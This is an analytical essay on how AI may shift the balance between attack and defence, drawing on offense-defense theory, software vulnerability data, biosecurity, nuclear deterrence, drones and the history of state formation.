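In both columns, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Ratio-for-success, the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, follows the same pattern. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs an effort of 2 against a defender with an effort of 5, a ratio of 2.5. Against a defender with an effort of 9, the attacker needs 10, and the ratio falls to 0.9. Once the defender has found all ten flaws, the attacker can't find a usable one with any amount of effort.

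The early part of the curve can last a long time. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side can find 50, the attacker expects 47.5 usable ones. A tenfold improvement on both sides raises that to 250. One further doubling would reduce it to zero, but there would be little sign of that during the tenfold improvement. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program has, so we can't use the model to work out how close the turning point is.

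AI fits this kind of analysis unusually well because running more copies of a program is cheap. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), by Garfinkel and Dafoe, contrasts such growth in quantity with new kinds of force. The first dreadnought battleships built by Britain and Germany changed naval warfare in ways that were hard to foresee. The effects of their later race to build more dreadnoughts were easier to predict. AI will bring both kinds of change, but the model covers only growth in quantity.

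### Four conditions for the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it could also arise without them. Each can fail:

- Local defence superiority: a full effort at any one point stops the attack there. This fails if the defender finds a flaw but can't close it, for instance because customers don't install the patch.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. This fails if developers add new flaws as fast as defenders find the old ones.
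- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker can reach a point that the defender has left open. This fails if both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws in the same order. Equal effort then leaves no gap, and growth never helps the attacker.
- Aggregative success: an attack that succeeds at one point achieves something overall, and one that fails everywhere achieves nothing. The first part fails if the attacker needs several flaws at once, which is the purpose of layered defences. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four unknown flaws in Windows. The second part fails if many leaks, each too small to matter, add up to a serious loss.

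When both sides scale up, missile attacks probably saturate the defence. In a standard model, A missiles attack a ship that fires D interceptors. Each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits on the ship is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.8, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce four hits, and 100 against 100 produce 40. The attacker gains whenever both sides grow by the same factor, whatever their starting size. A solid wall of interceptors would stop the missiles, but interceptors would get in each other's way long before they were dense enough to form one.

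Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better than interceptors, because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. They therefore consider it plausible, but far from certain, that a very large defensive swarm could fill the air around a target.

The most hopeful exception for a world of widespread AI is the case where attackers and defenders use similar tools. If they all search with the same few models, their discoveries should overlap more than those of human experts who each have their own methods. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap helps the defender. This holds only if the defender searches at least as thoroughly as the attackers and acts on what it finds.

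### Many attackers and unequal defenders

The software model has one attacker and treats everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender. When many actors hold a technology, many attackers choose among many defenders, some much weaker than others. The following extension uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula but is not in their paper.

Suppose three organisations each run their own program with ten flaws. The strong one has a defensive effort of 9, the middle one 5 and the weak one 1. An attacker can direct an effort of 5 at each. AI then multiplies everyone's effort by the same amount:

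| Growth in everyone's effort | Usable flaws: strong defender | Middle defender | Weak defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 times | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 4 times | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 times | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 16 times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first doubling makes two of the three defenders completely safe and nearly doubles the danger to the third, weak one, while the average danger hardly changes. The weak defender isn't better off than at the start until its effort has grown more than five times. Attackers who want money from anyone will target the weak defender, so the average is a poor guide to the number of successful attacks. But an attacker who wants the weights of one company's best model has to get past that company's defences, even if everyone else's are weak.

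Having many attackers makes small gaps more dangerous. A defender that has found nine of its ten flaws is fairly safe from one attacker who finds a single flaw at random, because the attacker has only a 10 percent chance of finding the one the defender missed. If 20 such attackers search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 88 percent, even though none of them is strong.

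Defenders can gain as much from numbers if they run the same program and share what they find. Twenty defenders who each found one of the ten flaws at random would together find about 8.8 of them on average. But they have to tell each other, agree on a fix and install it, whereas a single attacker who finds a flaw can use it immediately. The holders left exposed are likely to be those with unusual or old software, or with nobody to install updates. A world could therefore become safer for most holders while the weakest lost what they had, which would fail the strict test of system stability.

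### Why the middle can be worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that easier attack makes states worse off only up to a point, whereas most supporters of offense-defense theory think it always does. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears, and the winner takes the loser's resources and no longer needs an army. If neither attacks, both keep paying for arms.

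The simplest version has four possible outcomes:

| | Attacking a peaceful neighbour pays | It doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have the advantage | Offensive war: both attack | Security dilemma: both stay peaceful if each expects the other to, and both attack otherwise |
| Defenders have the advantage | "Rope-a-dope": one attacks, and the other is glad to be the defender | Stable deterrence: neither attacks |

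In the security dilemma in this table, both states prefer peace, and each knows the other does. But a state that expects an attack does better by attacking too than by defending, so fear can start a war even without greed or hidden information.

In the fuller version, states choose their arms first. While defenders have a strong advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack and both states live well. As attack gets easier, each state needs more arms to keep the peace, until they can't afford enough and war breaks out. Beyond that point, once attackers have the advantage, making attack even easier improves matters because states spend less on arms and wars end sooner. States spend less because who attacks starts to matter more than who has the bigger army.

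In the model, if an attacker's arms count q times as much as a defender's and both sides have equal arms, each military operation ends in a stalemate with probability 1/(q + 1). The war continues after a stalemate.

| Attacker's advantage, q | Gain in the chance of winning from 1 percent more arms | Average number of operations in a war |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (strong defence) | 0.09 points | 10 |
| 1 (neither) | 0.25 points | 2 |
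| 9 (strong attack) | 0.09 points | 1.1 |

A war would last longest when defence is strong, which helps deter countries from starting one. Arms are worth the most when attack is moderately easy, so both keeping the peace and fighting a war use up more of the two countries' resources. Their combined welfare is therefore highest when defence is strong, second highest when attack is very easy, and lowest in between.

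Bressler and colleagues' main historical examples are Japan and China. For more than a century, Japanese warlords with temporary armies and strong castles fought without a lasting result. In the late sixteenth century, professional armies and siege cannon let warlords take castles and hold large territories, and within a few decades Japan was a single state at peace. In China, the state of Qin used better siege equipment and large standing armies to conquer its rivals in nine years.

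In these examples, the "second best" outcome is a single ruler. Welfare is high because the ruler has nobody left to arm against, so the outcome fails every test of pluralism. The model measures what states have available to spend and leaves out how the winner treats the people it has conquered. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation can entrench a bad regime, and say their analysis doesn't support uniting the whole world by conquest. The model also has only two states, so it can't represent several states balancing against a stronger one. If even the winner of a war would lose more than it gained, as it might against a country with nuclear weapons, neither state attacks, however easy attack is.

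The warning about cases between strong defence and easy conquest is more useful for AI than the argument in favour of easy conquest. A technology that weakened strong defences without making attacks decisive would leave states paying for a permanent arms race and still at risk of long wars.

### Does easy attack cause war?

Critics have doubted that anyone can measure the balance well enough to test the theory. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars used the concept too vaguely. Some meant the ease of taking territory, while others meant the features of particular weapons or the resources an attacker needs. Fearon (1997) describes the practical difficulties in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. Several inventions usually arrive together, and there is no agreed way to add up their effects. In the nineteenth century, for example, armies learned to move faster, which helped attackers,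 while better rifles helped defenders. The same invention may also favour attack between one pair of states and defence between another.

Kaufmann and Glaser replied that nobody needs to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. Analysts can instead ask what ratio of forces a successful attack would need between any two countries, which military planners already try to estimate. Fearon finds this persuasive but points out that it gives a separate balance for each pair of countries, so it can't explain why some centuries have more war than others.

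Fearon prefers to judge the strength of attack and defence in each period by how its wars were fought. Long wars of attrition suggest that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack was. By this test, attack was easier from 1815 to 1913 than from 1648 to 1789. Wars between great powers lasted almost seven years on average in the earlier period and less than one in the later. The theory would predict more wars in the later period, but great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period and four times in the later, which is less than a third as often per year.

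Some of Fearon's evidence supports the theory that war is less likely when attack is harder. Distance makes attack harder, and 59 of 67 wars between states since 1815 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. No great-power war has followed the spread of nuclear weapons, which make conquest nearly impossible.

Fearon suggests that the nineteenth century was peaceful because easy attack made war a bigger gamble. Suppose two states divide a region, and each values territory at the square root of its size, so losing everything hurts more than doubling its share helps. If war gives either state everything with equal probability, each prefers any settlement that leaves it at least 25 percent. If a stalemate that leaves each with half is a third equally likely result, war is less risky, and each state holds out for at least 32 percent. That leaves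 fewer settlements that both prefer to fighting, so negotiations are more likely to fail. Before the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne after a war, but between 1815 and 1975, 44 percent of governments that started a war and lost it fell violently.

Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers treating easy conquest as a reason for caution. He also counts most of the years from 1815 to 1890 as favouring defence, partly because governments gave up Napoleon's mass armies after 1815 and partly because Britain opposed would-be conquerors. Fearon objects that including diplomacy makes the theory nearly circular, since it then amounts to little more than the claim that war is rarer when states act to prevent it.

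The four wars make it hard to believe that the technology of attack is the main cause of war, and Fearon thinks other causes usually matter more. But four wars are too few to show that easy attack promotes peace. The gamble argument also applies less well to many AI holders than to kings. A criminal group that attacks from another country under somebody else's name has much less to lose than a government that could lose its capital, so it has less reason to be careful.

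### Technology or strategy

Other critics say that the way people use weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Jonathan Shimshoni argued that a creative enough commander can nearly always find a way to attack successfully, whatever the technology. Fearon replies that this confuses the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. An army that learns to use tanks before its enemies do becomes stronger, but its enemies can learn too. Tanks helped Germany overrun France in 1940, yet many analysts thought defenders had the advantage when NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other with thousands of tanks. Similarly, the first company to automate break-ins would have a lead, but that might not be evidence that AI favours attack once everyone has it.

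This reply works only if the others have time to learn. Bressler and colleagues describe how armies adapted within wars. Attacks on the Western Front failed throughout 1915, but by 1918 new infantry and artillery tactics had made large advances possible. The Soviet Union lost four million soldiers in the second half of 1941, many of them surrounded, but by 1943 its defences were deep enough to stop a major German offensive at Kursk. France fell in six weeks, before it could adapt.

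Adaptation also limits how much anyone can forecast. In the article on foresight, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that both sides develop their tactics partly by trial and error, so a new kind of weapon's effect on the balance may not be clear until people have used the weapon. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how machine guns and barbed wire had already changed the balance between attack and defence.

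### One conqueror or general insecurity

Easy attack can lead to a single ruler, as in Japan and China, or to a world in which everyone can hurt everyone else and nobody wins. The outcome depends largely on what the attacker gains. Suppose five holders have 20 units each and every attack succeeds. If an attacker takes everything its victim has, a holder that keeps attacking before the others can act has 40 units after one attack and all 100 after four. If an attack instead destroys half of what the victim has and gives the attacker nothing, a round in which everyone is hit once leaves all five more frightened and with 10 units each, still a fifth of the total.

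In the first situation, Van Evera calls resources cumulative, meaning that each gain makes the next one easier. Small gains can then lead to dominance, and small losses can be fatal. Captured computing power would be cumulative if it still worked. Wiping a rival's servers or cutting its electricity is closer to the second situation, though an attacker can still use these methods for conquest by disabling everyone else at once and staying ahead while they rebuild.

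The attacker must also be able to keep what it takes. Japan's unifiers could both storm castles and hold territory. If taking a data centre is easy and defending one is nearly impossible, the first conqueror soon loses it to the next. This cycle could continue as long as several capable attackers remain, which is more likely when the means of attack are cheap and widely held. The first conqueror might escape the cycle by disarming the others before they can respond, or by having much better defences than they do.

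Van Evera notes that when attack is easy, states are quicker to help an aggressor's victims, because each can see that it may be next. That should make a single conqueror less likely. But their help may arrive too late if the attack takes only hours, and Van Evera thinks the other effects of easy attack outweigh this one.

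## Evidence on attack and defence in software, biology and nuclear forces

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the weapon, and so does the quality of the evidence. Software has the best records, because researchers log the flaws they find and the attacks they see. Biological and nuclear attacks have been so rare that analysts have to reason mainly from how the weapons work.

### Software: more flaws, somewhat more attacks

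Most publicly known software flaws get an entry in a catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of flaws that models find on an academic test called CyberGym rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

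The number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of an attack in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from the previous half-year, while published flaws rose by 45 percent. Dividing the 495 by the number of flaws published in the same six months gives a ratio of about 1.4 percent, down from the previous half-year and from 2.7 percent in late 2023. Because some of the 495 flaws were years old, this ratio is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. For flaws from 2025, CyberScoop reports that attackers used 422 of more than 40,000, or about 1 percent.

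The falling ratio is only mildly reassuring. Attacks often come months or years after publication, so there has been little time for attacks on most of the flaws published in 2026. The median time from publication to the first known attack also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier years. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, which is close to the general rate. Garrity, whose firm sells data of this kind, concludes that the effect of AI so far has been real but modest.

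Google's researchers see faster growth. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attack. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a pace that would put the full-year total about two thirds higher. The count is much lower than VulnCheck's, so the two firms are evidently measuring different things.

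Disruptions in the news are harder to interpret. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attacks with autonomous AI tools might move too fast for human defenders, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026). Hospitals, airlines and banks in the United States had outages that month, but International Business Times UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) attributes them to a mix of cyber incidents, software bugs and failed maintenance. No common campaign had been identified as of 18 November.

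### Why slow repair matters

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected partners a powerful model for finding flaws in critical software. Anthropic (2026) also searches open-source software itself and publishes counts of what happens to the results:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
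| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Each stage isn't an exact subset of the one before, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over about the next five months, the share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number without a fix tripled to almost 4,500.

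Critics prefer a lower figure than 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since then. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 counts only the ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so the programme as a whole may be doing better than its public part.

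There are too few people to handle the findings. Someone has to check each one, and Anthropic has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Passing on unchecked findings leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search in which every finding is checked before it is reported. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports, which suggests that they can keep up when the reports are few and good.

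Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model predicts an eventual advantage for defenders because it treats every flaw found as fixed. If a defender finds all ten flaws in a program but has repaired only 12 percent of them, the share in Anthropic's ledger, an attacker who also finds all ten can expect to use almost nine. Finding flaws faster doesn't help defenders if they can't repair them any faster. If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month and receive 80 reports, the queue stays short. If they receive 300, it grows by 200 a month, and a stronger AI model makes it grow faster by finding more flaws.

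Waiting also gives other people time to find the same flaw. Entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and VulnCheck thinks this is partly because others found the same flaws while the findings were in the queue. Attackers with similar models could find them too.

A software patch can itself create danger, because anyone who compares the old version of the program with the new one can see where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to speed up this comparison, since it takes less effort than finding an unknown flaw. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that was disclosed in February. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Customers who install updates slowly can therefore be worse off after a flaw is discovered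 than before. Many of them have little choice. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

### Biology: one success and eight billion people to protect

A software company can send a fix to all its customers in an afternoon. Protecting people against a new disease takes far longer, and a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it. An attacker may therefore need to succeed only once, while the authorities have to stop every attempt or contain the resulting outbreak.

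Having many possible attackers makes this worse. Suppose one person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, wants to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55 percent. That would rise to 98 percent if AI raised each person's chance to 5 percent, and fall to 8 percent if safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent.

No one knows the real numbers, but this reasoning is why Fearon (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, worries less about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. States can expect retaliation, and they have no easy way to keep a disease from reaching their own people.

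Analysts disagree about how much AI helps such attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Miles Brundage argues that AI can replace the expert staff and costly research that only states used to have, and that models good enough to do this will probably spread faster than effective safeguards. Fearon argues that advice alone doesn't remove the difficulty of producing and delivering an agent on a large scale, and that large-scale work is easier for the authorities to detect. He also cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, which found that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. An agent that spread by itself would avoid much of the production problem,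 and Fearon mentions that AI might make such agents easier to develop.

Defenders can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone. If each infected person infects three others, an epidemic shrinks once more than two thirds of people are immune. If masks and better ventilation halve transmission, each case leads to 1.5 others and the threshold falls to one third. Such measures work against many diseases, including unknown ones, so governments can put them in place before an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen their orders, which lowers every attacker's chances.

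Defending against an outbreak is difficult because outbreaks can spread so quickly. One that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slows it. AI could make vaccine design very quick, but trials, manufacture and distribution would still take time, and poorer countries would probably wait longest. Early detection helps by letting work on a vaccine start sooner, and masks and clean air help by slowing the outbreak in the meantime.

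### Nuclear forces: whether retaliation stays secure

Nuclear weapons are the best protection against conquest that any state has found. A state with a secure retaliatory force can destroy some of an attacker's cities even after a first strike. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but no longer needs a powerful ally to deter an invasion. AI could remove this protection if it let an attacker find and destroy every weapon in a first strike, or if it made missile defence good enough to stop any that survived.

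Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and nobody can rehearse it. If each weapon's fate is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is as follows:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 20 weapons | 100 weapons | 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
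| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

An attacker that destroys each of 300 targets with 99.9 percent reliability still faces about a one in four chance that at least one survives to retaliate. The attacker also couldn't know in advance whether its true reliability was 99.9 percent or 95 percent. The defender can use decoys to make the attack harder. A state with only 20 weapons is much more vulnerable to such an attack.

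Missile defence has similar problems. Missiles can change course at random, so no computer can predict their paths, and decoys multiply the number of objects to track. A state that still felt unsafe could turn to other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Doubts about the nuclear balance predate today's AI models. RAND (2018) brought together experts on AI and nuclear security, and warned that the balance depended on conditions that might not hold. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, later argued that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible even for a superintelligent computer. Proofs that a task is impossible in this sense usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and often rest on unproven assumptions, so they support Fearon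 less strongly than his point about testing does.

The Modern War Institute recently argued for the opposite view, that superintelligence might override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. One such attack could stop every launcher at once, which would violate the table's assumption of independence. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to physically destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy regained control. He also expects states to isolate their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

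The two sides disagree mostly about timing. Countermeasures such as new submarines take years to build, but a state could gain a lead in AI within months. Fearon admits that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. His argument is strongest for a state with a large, varied arsenal that has had warning, and weakest for a state with a small arsenal that faces a sudden advance.

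Even if he is right, unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. According to LawAI, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and everyone is in danger if it fails, whoever wins.

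### Whom a retaliatory force protects

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Some others rely on a nuclear ally's promise to defend them, which is less reliable the more the ally has to risk to keep it. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail against a stronger opponent. Nuclear threats work best when the threatening state's survival is at stake. A threat of nuclear war to stop a rival from taking a small island or growing richer is hard to believe.

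Nuclear deterrence gives companies little protection. No government would plausibly launch nuclear missiles because a foreign state had stolen a laboratory's model weights or disabled a data centre. A company also has no nuclear weapons to deter its own government, which can seize its chips with a court order and a few police officers.

Citizens may be in an even worse position, because a retaliatory force protects whoever controls the state. A ruler who used AI to take power at home would therefore be protected from outside intervention. North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, deter an invasion that might otherwise free its people.

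### Drones and autonomous weapons

Drones have helped both attackers and defenders. Fearon cites Azerbaijan, which used them to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine, which used them to stall Russia's advance. Both exploited the technology early, so part of their success came from a temporary lead.

Drones spread so fast because they are cheap. Small attack drones often cost several hundred dollars, and Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024. The long-range Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each by most estimates, while an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million. At $40,000 each, a hundred Shaheds cost as much as one interceptor. Ukraine has responded with guns, jamming and interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, so the attacker has a price advantage only when the defender uses expensive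 interceptors.

Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war, because better targeting is most dangerous to troops who have to cross open ground. This argument applies to taking territory but not to raids, where the attacker doesn't have to stay. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Some were bombers in Russia's nuclear forces, but the attack left Russia's submarines and mobile missiles untouched.

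Most of these drones still needed human pilots. More autonomy would let one person direct many drones and make jamming less useful, because a drone that steers itself needs no radio link. The number of drones an army could use at once would then depend more on its factories than on its supply of trained operators.

### Does the balance ever change?

All this might matter less if attack and defence always stay roughly level, as Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. Death rates from conflict show no clear trend over several centuries, although weapons have changed enormously. Tabarrok suggests this is because states rarely keep a new weapon secret for long, so its inventor soon has to defend against it and has a strong incentive to develop a counter.

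*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply, argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Wars tend to last longer when defence is strong, so they can kill more people than an easy conquest. The balance also differs from one pair of opponents to another, which a worldwide average hides. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago could have held.

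Territory is an imperfect measure too. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945, mainly because empires broke up, so the trend depends heavily on the period chosen. Political organisation and transport also affect how much land one government can hold.

The reply argues more convincingly that a temporary advantage can have permanent effects. A conquered society gains nothing if its conqueror's weapon becomes obsolete a century later, and an attacker who knows its advantage won't last has a reason to attack sooner. Tabarrok was discussing whether an AI system could defeat humanity, and the reply adds that such a system might not need defences against its own weapons, for instance if it made the air unbreathable. People who control AI would need such defences, so Tabarrok's mechanism applies more strongly where people remain in control. Even there, it works only if the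 victims survive long enough to copy the weapon.

The worst conflicts have also become deadlier. According to the reply, wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterwards. One reader attributed this instead to wars now involving more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the global rate.

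### How the domains compare

| | What slows the defender | What a successful attacker can gain | Who has the best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Checking, repairing and installing | Data, money, control of machines | Owners who can update their systems quickly |
| Biology | Detection, trials, manufacture | Little that it can keep | Countries with strong public health systems |
| Nuclear forces | Rebuilding a force that has become vulnerable | Possibly dominance | A few states with varied arsenals |
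| Drones | Producing enough cheap interceptors | Damage, and some territory | Armies holding ground |

Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to others, so an attacker can choose whichever method the victim has neglected. A nuclear arsenal deters an invader whose location is known, but it does nothing against a disease of unknown origin and is poorly suited to stopping thousands of small thefts over the internet.

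The likely results of attacks also differ. Biological weapons would leave everyone less safe without making anyone dominant, whereas a successful first strike on a rival's nuclear forces could leave one state in charge. Results are hardest to predict in software, because a vandal can use the same flaw as a government seeking lasting control of its rivals' computers. The balance between attack and defence can also change fastest in software, because a new model can find flaws on the day it is finished and repairs could in principle follow within hours, while vaccines take months and submarines take years.

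## How economies of scale turn widespread weapons into central power

A weapon can spread to almost everyone while a few actors gain most of the power. In the eighteenth century a musket was cheap, but an army of 50,000 musketeers needed regular pay, about 50 tonnes of bread a day, months of drill, and officers who could move it around a battlefield. A large state could provide all this at a lower cost per soldier than a small one, which economists call an economy of scale. AI may work the same way, because anyone can copy a published model but few can afford to run ten thousand copies of it.

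### Orwell's rule

Many people expect cheap weapons to spread power. George Orwell made the best-known case for this view in his October 1945 newspaper article *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the musket, which workshops almost anywhere could produce, had made the American and French revolutions possible.

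Orwell thought the atomic bomb would concentrate power. By his count, five states could fight a major war in 1939 and three in 1945, and the number might fall to two. He expected states with the bomb to avoid fighting each other and to dominate everyone else. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might equally have brought back barbarism.

Orwell was right about the two superpowers and about their avoiding a direct war. He was much too pessimistic about everyone else, since most of the European colonies won independence within thirty years. His rule also does not fit the musket well, which armed the American rebels but also Frederick the Great's Prussia and Napoleon's armies, because he considered the price of one weapon and said little about the cost of using a hundred thousand together.

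### What gets cheaper with size

Border defence is the simplest example of economies of scale. A square country 100 kilometres across that paid 1 unit a year to defend each kilometre of its border would pay 400 units a year. A square country 200 kilometres across would have four times the land and, at the same population density, four times the taxpayers. Its border would be only twice as long, so each taxpayer would pay half as much.

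Fixed costs also favour size. If a cannon foundry costs 100 units to build and each gun then costs 1 unit, ten guns cost 11 units each and a hundred cost 2 each. Military schools, dockyards and tax offices work in much the same way.

Some problems also grow with a state's size. Orders take longer to reach a distant garrison, and officials far from the capital can steal more easily. Before the railways, armies had to carry their supplies or take them from the surrounding farms, so a very large army soon ran out of food. In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to feed armies of millions. Economies of scale therefore favour larger states only up to a certain size, which changes with technology.

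### Gunpowder and the size of states

The economic historian Richard Bean argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that changes in warfare at the end of the Middle Ages raised the minimum size a state needed to defend itself. Siege cannon could knock down the castles from which local lords had defied their kings, and few lords could afford cannon. Royal incomes grew at about the same time. Bean cites an estimate that the Spanish royal treasury took in 800,000 maravedis in 1470 and 22 million in 1504. In the High Middle Ages, the English crown had perhaps three or four times the real revenue per person of the French crown, but by the early sixteenth century it had only about a third more.

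Cannon centralized power to different degrees in different regions. In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the historian William McNeill described how rulers in parts of Asia used a near-monopoly of heavy artillery to hold large empires together. In western Europe, Italian engineers responded to cannon by building low, thick earthen walls faced with brick, which could absorb cannon fire. These fortresses kept any one ruler from conquering the whole region, but they cost too much for small lords to build. McNeill also stressed drill, which turned recruits into units that obeyed a distant government.

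The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war was the main force behind the modern state. To win wars, rulers needed money and men, and to get them they built tax offices, courts and supply services that outlasted the wars. Russia relied mostly on coercion and the Dutch Republic mostly on commercial wealth. States that could draw on both, such as France and Britain, eventually had the advantage. In an earlier book, Tilly estimated that Europe contained some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

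Historians still dispute how much of this was due to war. Some researchers give more weight to economic change, which let small, rich territories survive for centuries. *War Did Make States* uses a new measure of territorial concentration to revive the older argument for war's role. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* recounts that the pattern didn't repeat everywhere, since wars in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries often failed to produce strong tax systems. Scholars have blamed weak existing governments, social divisions, and land so thinly populated that it wasn't worth fighting for.

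### Money and victory in 374 battles

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, tested whether money had become more important in European warfare. They collected 374 battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and compared the two sides' tax revenues. Up to 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue didn't help. After 1650 the richer side consistently won more often than its opponent, and was up to three times as likely to win.

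In the statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raises the richer side's chance of success from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. Differences in population have no systematic effect.

The evidence that money mattered more after 1650 is weaker than the evidence that it mattered. Once Gennaioli and Voth allow for population, allies and naval battles, they have only 38 battles from before 1650 and 215 from after. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the earlier period and 0.62 in the later one, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could easily be chance. They also present their results as correlations. Victory may have caused some of the wealth, because a state that kept winning could tax what it had conquered.

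Armed forces grew very unevenly in this period, as these figures from Gennaioli and Voth show:

| Soldiers and sailors | 1550 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 57,000 | 268,000 |
| Austria | 9,000 | 253,000 |
| England | 66,000 | 188,000 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140,000 | 150,000 |
| Spain | 163,000 | 126,000 |

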